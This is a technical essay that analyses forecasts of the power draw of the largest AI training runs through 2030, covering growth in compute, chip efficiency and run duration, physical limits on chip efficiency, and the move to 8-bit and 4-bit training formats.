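EPRI had two estimates of efficiency growth, both measured as a chip's peak speed divided by its thermal design power. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that efficiency grew 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years, across 47 chips used from 2010 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the leading chips. EPRI counts nine of them and gives an interval of 30–60% a year for the growth rate.

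Part of the difference arises because the 26% rate is for 32-bit arithmetic, while the 40% rate is for the 16-bit arithmetic that most training runs use. Chipmakers have added special circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. On the H100, these make 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, compared with about eight times on the average chip that Epoch AI studied. A trend in 32-bit speed doesn't include this gain, so 40% is probably closer to the actual rate for training clusters. However, the 40% rate comes from a very small sample chosen for commercial success.

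EPRI averaged the two rates to get 33%. For its higher estimate, it added a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years, assuming that developers get the full theoretical doubling. That doubling is a factor of about 1.15 a year, and 1.33 × 1.15 is about 1.53, which EPRI gives as 52%.

The newest chips at the time gave conflicting evidence about which rate was right. Nvidia's B200 was 62% more efficient than the H100 and came two years later, a gain of 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e and came 13 months later, a gain of about 60% a year.

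### How long a run can last

Training runs for notable models had lengthened by 26% a year since 2010, and those for the largest models by about 50% a year since 2018. EPRI nevertheless assumed that runs would lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because many already lasted more than 100 days and a developer that trains for too long falls behind its competitors.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting later lets it buy faster chips for the same money but leaves less time to use them. If computing power per dollar grows continuously at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T performs an amount of compute proportional to

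e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. Any longer run would lose to one that started later on better hardware.

Here g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated it at 0.281 for hardware, which gives a maximum of 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because they get more out of each FLOP. An earlier study had found a 44-fold improvement in seven years, which adds 0.541. The sum is 0.822, which lowers the maximum to 1/0.822, or 1.2 years. This is the source of the 14–15 months that EPRI cites.

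That limit now looks too long. A later Epoch AI update used faster algorithmic progress, at 3x a year, and hardware improvement of 1.35x a year. The natural logarithms of these factors add to 1.40, so the limit falls to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. EPRI's white paper cites the same 3x rate for algorithms elsewhere but keeps the older limit.

Growing budgets also affect the limit on the length of a training run. If a developer could not add chips during a run, waiting to start would also give it more money, and the 2022 growth rates would give a limit of 6.5 months. In practice, developers can add chips. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but cannot change the algorithm it started with, which gives a limit of 10.2 months. Much of the compute in such a run arrives late and goes into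 an algorithm that is already out of date.

These limits are less strict than the formula implies. New chip generations arrive a year or more apart, so delaying a 100-day run by a month usually won't get it better hardware. A company also keeps its cluster after the run, so buying early is less wasteful than the model assumes. Sevilla and colleagues argue that their main conclusions would still hold if hardware progress were uneven, and that uncertainty and breakdowns favor even shorter runs.

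EPRI assumes that training runs lengthen by 10–20% a year, which keeps them within the newer limit. Over five years, runs would grow from 100 days to between 161 and 249 days, or up to about eight months. At 26% a year, they would reach 318 days and exceed the limit.

Slower growth in training time raises the power forecast because much of the growth in compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the largest models' training time has grown 1.53x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, training time accounts for about a third of this growth in compute. For compute to keep growing 4.2x a year while runs lengthen more slowly, clusters have to grow faster. If efficiency grows 1.42x a year, the middle of EPRI's range, power grows 1.97x a year when training time grows 1.5x, but 2.57x when training time grows 1.15x.

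### The Monte Carlo calculation

EPRI combined the three ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each growth rate and calculates the resulting growth in power. EPRI assumed that each rate is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median growth in power was 2.6x a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2x and 2.9x.

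The result can be reproduced from the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, which are 4.2x for compute, 1.42x for efficiency and 1.15x for duration. Dividing compute by the product of the other two gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57.

For the spread, the calculation uses natural logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction:

- Half the width of each interval is 0.154 for compute, 0.067 for efficiency and 0.044 for duration.
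- Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.174.
- If all three are 90% intervals, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 78% as wide, so its half-width is 0.135.
- Raising e to the power 0.135 gives 1.145. Dividing and multiplying 2.57 by this factor gives 2.25x and 2.94x.

This matches EPRI's range, which suggests that the simulation treated 33–52% and 10–20% as 90% intervals. However, EPRI describes the efficiency figures only as two plausible scenarios, not as bounds.

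The forecast also depends on its starting point. EPRI's main text mentions a baseline of around 100 MW, but the fitted trend in its appendix is about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from 80 MW gives the published range, from 4.1 GW at 2.2x a year to 16.4 GW at 2.9x. Starting from 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW, and starting from the 150 MW site where xAI trained Grok-3, the largest known run at the time, would give 8 to 31 GW.

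The table varies one input at a time, with the other two at their middle values. The projections start from 80 MW, and with all three inputs at their middle values, the largest run in 2030 needs 9 GW. The right-hand columns use a wider range of evidence. Growth in compute ranges from the rate with the AlphaGo models included to the rate for language models. Efficiency gains range from 26% a year to 40% a year plus the switch to 8-bit. Growth in duration ranges from zero to the past rate for the largest models.

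| Input | EPRI's growth factors | GW in 2030 | Wider range | GW in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 3.6x to 4.9x | 4.2 to 19 | 3.3x to 5.0x | 2.7 to 21 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.52x to 1.33x | 6.4 to 13 | 1.61x to 1.26x | 4.9 to 16 |
| Duration | 1.20x to 1.10x | 7.2 to 11 | 1.50x to 1.00x | 2.4 to 18 |

Training compute accounts for about 79% of the variance in forecast power in EPRI's simulation, compared with 15% for efficiency and 6% for duration. Duration's share is small only because EPRI gave it a narrow interval. With the wider range, duration matters nearly as much as compute.

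The simulation does not include utilization. Epoch AI found a weak upward trend of 1.1x a year among 22 models, with an interval that includes no growth. If utilization grew that fast, the middle forecast for 2030 would drop from 9 GW to 5.6 GW.

### When the inputs depend on each other

The simulation draws each rate independently, although EPRI warns that developers may use more efficient chips to train larger models instead of saving power. The switch to 8-bit arithmetic makes larger models especially likely, because it raises each chip's output as well as its output per watt.

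Developers' budgets are one way to gauge how strong this effect could be. EPRI estimates that AI chips gain about 30% a year in computing power per dollar and 40% in computing power per watt, so a dollar buys hardware with roughly the same power draw each year. If companies set a budget and buy as many chips as they can, power grows roughly in line with spending, even as chips become more efficient. EPRI cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that the cost of training the largest models grew 2.4x a year. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.3 and dividing by 1.4 gives power growth of 2.2x a year, the same as the historical rate in EPRI's data. The inputs are too rough for the exact match to mean much, but assuming that companies set a budget accounts for past power growth about as well as assuming that they set a compute target.

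EPRI defends its method on the grounds that compute has grown at a steady rate through many changes in the industry. It suggests a technical reason is that a larger run needs more data and more preliminary experiments, so developers may be unable to turn a sudden improvement in chips into a larger model right away.

Duration is even harder to separate from compute. In its summary of the forecast, Epoch AI cautions that limits on run duration could slow the growth of compute instead of speeding up the growth of clusters. If power continues to grow 2.2x a year, with efficiency and duration at their middle values, compute grows 3.6x a year. The largest run in 2030 would then have less than half the compute that growth of 4.2x a year would give.

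Ignoring these links probably makes the forecast's range too wide, because fast growth in compute would often coincide with fast growth in efficiency, and their effects on power partly cancel. It also raises the central estimate, since 2.6x a year assumes that companies fully make up for the slower growth in training duration.

For this reason EPRI also offers a simpler forecast that extrapolates from past growth in power. It fitted a trend to models that ranked in the top five by compute and had enough public information to estimate their power. The power of these models grew 2.2x a year. Because the largest run is usually above the average of the top five, EPRI raised the line to the 80th percentile of the scatter around it. The raised line reaches 80 MW in early 2025 and about 4 GW in 2030.

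The low end of the main forecast therefore continues the historical trend, and anything higher requires growth to accelerate. EPRI's other comparisons are lower still, reaching only about 2 GW in 2030 from the same 80 MW. One uses the growth in power for the leading AI supercomputers in the data of Pilz and colleagues, which was 1.95x a year. The other divides those systems' annual growth in speed, 2.5x, by efficiency growth of 1.33x, which gives 1.88x. However, power for the company-owned systems in that dataset grew 2.16x a year, which supports the simple extrapolation better than the average for all systems does.

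### The inputs against evidence from 2026

At EPRI's growth rates, the largest run would grow from 80 MW in early 2025 to between 340 and 570 MW in November 2026. The largest sites had a facility capacity of about 1.3 GW by then, so one of them could hold a run more than twice as large as the top of that range. Epoch AI's ten-month doubling time for the largest single site, equivalent to 2.3x a year, is near the bottom of EPRI's range of growth rates. This supports the forecast only indirectly, since, as EPRI notes, companies may keep their options open by building more capacity than any one run needs. EPRI also cites a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that the largest runs would need 5 GW by 2027. No single site is close to that, although Anthropic had in mind a network of sites.

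The forecast starts from training compute, but there are almost no new public figures to check it against. Growth of 4.2x a year from Grok-3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 implies a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. The largest known run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 was about a tenth of that size, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. Epoch AI still put growth for the largest language models at about 5x a year since 2020, but an average over several years may not show a recent pause.

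There may have been a real pause in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Josh You, one of the two principal investigators for the EPRI white paper, told Transformer that companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that such experiments need to come before a long and expensive pretraining run. If so, the large runs may only be delayed while companies finish these experiments.

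Developers of closed models could settle the question by publishing their training compute, but they seldom do. Epoch AI infers the figure for some of these models from benchmark scores. It estimated Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP this way and labeled the estimate low-precision. Such estimates cannot test whether compute is still growing on trend, because a better algorithm and a larger run can produce the same score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes newer estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. These show a company's resources, but its total training compute doesn't reveal the size of its largest run.

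Chip sales also indicate how fast runs can grow. If training duration grows 1.15x a year, the speed of the largest cluster must grow 3.65x a year for compute to grow 4.2x. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. The largest run can grow faster than total chip sales while it uses a small share of all chips, but its share would have to rise almost 1.5x a year, or more than sixfold over five years. Epoch AI makes a similar point about companies. Most AI chips probably still serve users other than the leading developers, but once those developers have a much larger share, their growth will depend on total production.

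There is even less evidence on run length. Epoch AI found training times for 38 large language models released after 2020, and these times grew by 1.4x a year. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The slowdown EPRI forecasts may therefore have already begun or may be years away. Developers rarely announce when a run starts, so outsiders will probably notice a change only after several more models have been released.

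Efficiency is the best-supported input to the forecast. Epoch AI still estimates that AI hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, and the comparison of Colossus with newer sites gave about 37%. Both are slightly above EPRI's lower estimate of 33%. New chips are also spreading quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that, according to Epoch AI data, the B300, a later chip than the B200, accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%.

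The weaker assumption is that overhead power stays in proportion to chip power. By EPRI's figures, a cluster draws 1,500 W per H100, of which the chip itself uses 700 W, or 47%. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers. If the difference reflects newer equipment and not just a different method, whole facilities have improved in efficiency more slowly than their chips, and a run of a given size will need more power than EPRI's model implies.

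## Estimates of where chip efficiency stops improving

Every forecast so far assumes that efficiency keeps growing by a steady percentage. At 1.34x a year, it would rise about 19-fold in ten years and 350-fold in twenty, but physical limits will eventually stop this growth. A chip calculates by moving electric charge, and each movement turns some energy into heat. Engineers can reduce this heat by moving less charge over shorter distances, but the signal must still stand out from the random thermal motion of electrons, and wires must still span the gaps between transistors.

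*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more energy-efficient CMOS processors can become. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the transistor technology in nearly all processors. The estimate covers only conventional chips, which compute digitally, represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose almost all the energy of each switch as heat.

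### Energy lost in transistors and wires

The model adds two costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches per FLOP) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues applied it to 4-bit arithmetic, because shorter numbers need less energy and they wanted an upper bound on efficiency.

At room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy barrier for holding a bit in a transistor is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much, because thermal noise would keep flipping a bit held at the minimum. The estimate of switches per FLOP starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches per FLOP. The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits and for transistors that idle less. The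 H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Wires lose energy because the chip has to charge them to send a signal. Their capacitance, the charge they hold per volt, has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per meter since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues allowed for a tenfold improvement. They estimated wire length at about five times the spacing between transistors, and assumed that each switch charges at least one wire. The theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 V, but they considered this unworkable in complex circuits and set the lower bound at 0.1 V.

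| Input | Most favorable | Least favorable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

If only switching used energy, the efficiency ceiling would be between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. If only wires used energy, these inputs would give a ceiling between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The paper lists an upper limit of 1.3 × 10^18 for wires, but this is probably a misprint, since its discussion of leakage uses about 10^19.

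A chip with as many transistors as the H100 would lose 520 W to current leaking through switched-off transistors if they leaked at the rate of older designs. Newer designs wrap the control gate around a raised fin, which cuts the loss to about 0.01 W, so the model leaves leakage out.

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from each range, sampling uniformly on a log scale and allowing for correlations between the inputs. The resulting efficiency ceilings had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Setting every input to the middle of its range gives a ceiling twice as high, with switching and wires each using about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP. The simulated result is lower because random draws often make one of these two energies much larger than the other, and the larger one accounts for most of the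 total.

### Conversion to 16 bits

A simple multiplier compares every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 16 therefore takes 4² = 16 times the energy. Dividing 4.7 × 10^15 by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12.

In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The range covers roughly one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so under their model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true ceiling is outside it.

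The estimate is probably optimistic for training clusters. It covers only the chip, and its wire lengths are those of the arithmetic circuits, not the connections to memory. By the paper's figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules), while moving one bit across a chip takes 600 fJ and reading one from external memory takes about 5,000 fJ. Chips reuse each number many times to reduce the energy spent moving data per operation, but data movement could still dominate energy use, as it did in the exascale designs.

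### When the trend would reach the ceiling

If efficiency grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years to reach a ceiling is the logarithm of the remaining improvement factor divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. The table counts years from 2022, when the H100 came out.

| Ceiling relative to the H100 | 1.26x a year | 1.34x a year | 1.40x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
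| 50 times | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| 207 times | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 30 | 24 | 21 |

Under the central estimate of the ceiling, the trend ends around 2040 if efficiency grows 1.34x a year, or around 2045 if it grows 1.26x a year. A tenfold error in the ceiling changes the date by only eight to ten years. The ceiling hardly matters for forecasts to 2030, because eight years of growth at 1.34x gives a tenfold gain, well below even the lowest estimate of the ceiling, a 50-fold gain.

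### Why growth could slow much earlier

These dates assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate until it stops, but the industry's own roadmap suggests that growth will slow earlier. Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, which projects that by 2037 the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nm, voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 V, and wire capacitance will not fall. Together these changes would reduce the wire energy of a given circuit by a factor of 1.7 in fifteen years, or less than 4% a year. Efficiency growth of 1.34x a year would require an 81-fold gain over those fifteen years, so nearly all of it would have to come from better designs and shorter number formats.

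*Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, published in Sandia News by the US nuclear weapons laboratory, is similarly cautious. Performance per watt rose about 40,000-fold in the 25 years between ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, and Frontier, or 1.53x a year. Lower-energy transistors contributed a factor of 200, and better architecture, packaging, memory and software contributed another 200. Sandia expects only another factor of two from transistors on the current path, and at most 50 before they reach the limit set by thermal noise. If transistors stopped improving and everything else continued at its old pace, efficiency would grow only 1.24x a year. Sandia doubts that even this could last, because system design also has limited room to improve.

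Recent chips offer some evidence that efficiency gains are slowing at a fixed number format. In the blog post *reversible*, Greg Laughlin, an astronomer at Yale, gives Nvidia's B200 a peak of 2 × 10^16 4-bit FLOP/s at 1 kW. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists its 2026 successor, Rubin, at 5 × 10^16 and roughly 2 kW. Together, these figures imply a 25% gain in efficiency in two years, or 1.12x a year. Sharma finds that Rubin is no more efficient per chip than the B200, but his efficiency figure for the B200 is twice what Laughlin's numbers imply. I put little weight on either comparison because both use advertised peaks. Rubin has much faster memory and links between chips, which can save energy in real work without raising the peak.

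Some engineers put the ceiling on efficiency much lower. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a typical floor of about 100 fJ per operation for CMOS, citing Ho and colleagues among others. The H100 uses 700 fJ per 16-bit operation, so that floor would allow only a sevenfold gain over it. At 1.34x growth a year, efficiency would reach that limit by about 2029. However, Ho and colleagues' own central estimate is 3.4 fJ at 16 bits. The B200 also already uses only about 50 fJ per 4-bit operation at its peak, so a floor of 100 fJ cannot apply to all number formats.

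*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) treats 1 to 100 fJ per operation as a target for new kinds of devices. That is 100 to 10,000 times less energy than today's whole systems use. Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling falls inside that range, so they expect conventional chips to eventually reach efficiencies that the 2026 paper reserves for new devices. The two works differ over the energy used outside the transistor, but they agree more closely on the individual switch. The 2026 paper puts the floor for reliable logic at 4 × 10^-19 joules, and Sandia's 50-fold limit implies a floor of about 10^-19 joules. Both are within Ho and colleagues' range.

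### Landauer's limit

A more fundamental limit applies to any computer that discards information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterward it is in one known state. The bit's entropy, a measure of the number of possible states, has therefore fallen, and the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy elsewhere to rise by at least as much. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, which allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Physicists have since measured the heat from erasing single bits and come close to the limit, but only an infinitely slow erasure would reach it exactly.

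Converting the minimum energy of erasing a bit into a limit on FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten for 8-bit arithmetic, because turning two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits and intermediate steps erase slightly more. That gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times Forethought's estimate of today's efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* allows up to 16 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit by less than half.

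In *Bit operations*, an undated post written after GPT-4's release, Laughlin extrapolated the efficiency of TOP500 supercomputers to this limit. He found that they had become about 1,000 times as efficient in twenty years, or 1.41x a year, and would reach Landauer's limit in about fifty more. Fifty years at that rate is a 30-million-fold gain. It would raise efficiency from 6 × 10^10 64-bit FLOP per joule, roughly that of the best machines of 2023, to about 2 × 10^18, which matches Landauer's limit if each operation erases around 200 bits. If each operation erased 64 bits, supercomputers would reach the limit only about three years later. An earlier working paper by Laughlin and colleagues, described in Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), put the possible improvement at more than ten million times. A ten-million-fold gain would take about 47 years at the same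 rate.

The growth rate affects the estimate far more than the number of erasures does. The same gain would take 59 years at 1.34x a year, but nearly 500 years at 1.036x a year, the rate at which the leading Green500 score has grown since June 2022. Laughlin's date is a useful measure of how far away the limit is, but conventional chips would have to stop improving decades before it.

The distance between the two ceilings is easiest to see at 4 bits. By Forethought's method, an operation would erase about five bits and need at least 1.4 × 10^-20 joules. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 2.1 × 10^-16, about 15,000 times as much. With their inputs in the middle of each range, the gap comes from three sources:

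- A reliable switch uses about 60 times the energy of an ideal erasure.
- A multiplier makes about 300 switches to erase five bits, which is another factor of 60.
- Charging wires, together with the uncertainty in the inputs, adds a factor of about four.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a modern logic gate uses 1,000 to 1 million times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit each time it switches.

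### What could raise the ceiling

Shorter number formats raise the number of operations per joule without any new physics. If a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, the efficiency ceiling is more than 3,000 times the H100's current efficiency. Moving to 4 bits, like moving to 8, is a one-time gain, and it helps only if models train as well with the shorter numbers.

Light can carry signals without charging a wire, and in-memory computing performs arithmetic where the data is stored. If such methods eliminated all the wire energy in Ho and colleagues' model, transistor switching would still limit the chip to about 1.9 × 10^16 4-bit FLOP per joule, four times the central estimate. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the model leaves out most of the energy that today's systems use to access memory.

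Analog chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents, so a single device can perform an operation that would take many digital switches. They are less precise than digital chips, but neural networks tolerate some error. *Predictive first-principles simulations* argues that running a trained network could use less energy per switch than reliable digital logic requires. Training is more demanding because errors can build up over millions of updates.

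Landauer's limit falls in proportion to temperature. *Slysh haloes* (2026), an astronomy paper on detecting waste heat from alien computers, calculates that a computer at 10 K could do thirty times as many erasures per joule as one at 300 K. On Earth, refrigeration would cancel this gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 29 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 10 K to 300 K, so each joule used for computing would take 30 joules in total. According to the paper, a computer far from a star would avoid this extra energy use because its surroundings are already cold.

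Only reversible computing could pass Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information. An ordinary chip turns the energy of a signal into heat whenever a bit changes, while a reversible one raises and lowers its voltages gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. Without erasure, intermediate results would soon fill the memory, but in the 1970s Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can clear them by running its steps backward, as Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* explains. Reversible chips have to run slowly to save energy, because slower voltage changes waste less of it. An operator would therefore need more chips for the same output, which is a poor trade when chips are expensive but a better one when power is fixed.

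In Sandia's simulations, a simple reversible circuit used over 99% less energy than a conventional one, even after allowing for its extra complexity. However, the simulations assumed a 350 nm manufacturing process, which is much coarser than today's 3 nm processes. Sandia has also made a small reversible test chip, a 720-stage circuit that passes bits along a line, and was still testing it when it described the work. Superconducting circuits have come closer to Landauer's limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder that used 24kT per junction, about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature. An adder is much simpler than a processor that could train a model, and a superconducting one also needs a refrigerator.

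## How AI training differs from supercomputer benchmarks

Two supercomputers with similar LINPACK scores can differ widely in how much AI training they can do. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. Eagle runs LINPACK only 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku, but its theoretical 8-bit speed is nearly seven times as high because it has GPUs and Fugaku does not.

Such a gap is easy to correct for if it stays constant. If AI training always achieved five times as many FLOP per joule as LINPACK, both would grow at the same rate, and a forecaster would only need to multiply the LINPACK figure by five. If the ratio changes, the LINPACK trend gives the wrong growth rate for AI training. For Nvidia's chips, the ratio was almost constant until 2022 but has changed greatly since.

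### Why shorter numbers need less energy

The energy a multiplier uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume in their model. Going from 64 bits to 16 should therefore cut that energy 16-fold. The energy used to move numbers falls only fourfold, because there are a quarter as many bits to move. The total efficiency gain should be between fourfold and 16-fold, depending on how much of a chip's energy goes to arithmetic.

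Real chips fit this range. AMD rates the MI250X, Frontier's accelerator, at 96 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix arithmetic and 383 trillion for 16-bit, a ratio of 4. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion and 989 trillion, a ratio of 15. Each chip's rated power is the same in both formats, so these are also the ratios of peak efficiency.

Nvidia's two data center generations before the H100, the V100 of 2017 and the A100 of 2020, both had a ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit performance of 16. From the V100 to the H100, 64-bit and 16-bit efficiency therefore grew at almost the same rate. This helps explain why Pilz and colleagues' rate for AI supercomputers is so close to the rate for TOP500 machines.

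### What Nvidia gave up after the H100

The table shows how the balance shifted in later chips. Speeds are theoretical peaks per GPU in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity. They come from Nvidia's published specifications for Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. The power ratings for the two Blackwell chips are from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, and Rubin's is a rough figure from Sharma.

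| Chip | Watts | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit ÷ 64-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 700 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15 |
| Blackwell | 1,200 | 40 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 63 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | 1.4 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | about 2,000 | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 121 |

Ratios this far above 16 reflect Nvidia's choice to use chip area for short formats, since the extra energy that longer numbers need cannot explain them. Blackwell Ultra is the extreme case, 50% faster than Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic but with almost no 64-bit speed. In 64-bit arithmetic, peak efficiency fell from 96 billion FLOP/s per watt on the H100 to 33 billion on Blackwell and 1 billion on Blackwell Ultra, then recovered to about 17 billion on Rubin.

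KAIROS, the Green500 leader, achieves 73 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt for the whole machine. A Blackwell machine could not match that even if its Blackwell chips ran at their full 64-bit peak and its CPUs, memory and network used no power. Replacing Hopper chips (the H100's generation) with Blackwell chips would have moved a machine down the Green500 ranking.

But this choice explains only part of the slowdown in supercomputer efficiency. If Nvidia had kept the H100's ratio of 15, Blackwell would deliver about 167 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s at 1.47 times the H100's efficiency, and a machine like KAIROS might score 108 billion FLOP/s per watt. AMD's trend line reaches 184 billion in June 2026. On a logarithmic scale, Nvidia's choice accounts for about two-fifths of the shortfall.

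Efficiency at a fixed number format seems to have slowed too, so Nvidia's cuts to 64-bit speed may not explain all of the slowdown. The Green500's leading score rose only 16% from June 2022 to November 2024, when Hopper was replacing older chips and Nvidia had not yet made those cuts. The best AMD-based score rose just 10% over the same period, even though AMD kept strong 64-bit arithmetic in its MI300A.

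Nvidia now uses software to partly substitute for native 64-bit hardware, by combining many lower-precision operations. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin at 200 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication with this method, six times its native speed. At 2,000 W, that is 100 billion FLOP/s per watt, barely above the H100, and it is unclear whether TOP500's requirement for full 64-bit arithmetic would allow the method. Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers World-Class Supercomputers for Science* (2026) describes a rack with 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of native 64-bit speed, twice that of the standard 72-GPU rack. Its AI speed also doubles, so the rack probably just holds twice as many GPUs.

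The same thing may now be happening to 16-bit arithmetic. Peak 16-bit efficiency rose only 1.4-fold from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, or 1.09x a year, with no gain after Blackwell. Peak 8-bit efficiency rose 3.1-fold over the same period, or 1.33x a year. A forecaster who relies on 16-bit ratings could conclude that AI hardware has stalled when it is still improving for anyone who trains in 8 bits.

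The earlier figure of a 25% gain in 4-bit efficiency from the B200 to Rubin was calculated from a B200 rating that included sparsity. The table shows that without sparsity, Rubin is about twice as efficient as Blackwell.

### Training in 8 bits

Developers can use these faster formats only if their models still learn properly. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as widely adopted. The main difficulty is adding thousands of products without losing the small ones. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that Hopper keeps only 13 or 14 fractional bits in these running totals. DeepSeek therefore moved its partial sums to ordinary 32-bit circuits every 128 elements when training DeepSeek-V3. Measurements on Blackwell show 25 fractional bits, which should make this workaround less necessary.

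### Training in 4 bits

A 4-bit floating-point number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes this usable by dividing numbers into blocks of 16 and storing an 8-bit scale factor with each block, so storage comes to about 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia adds two techniques during training:

- A Hadamard transform mixes the values within a group, so that one extreme value doesn't force the rest toward zero.
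- Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values, with odds that make the errors cancel on average. For example, 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time.

Nvidia used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It also did a little worse on coding tests.

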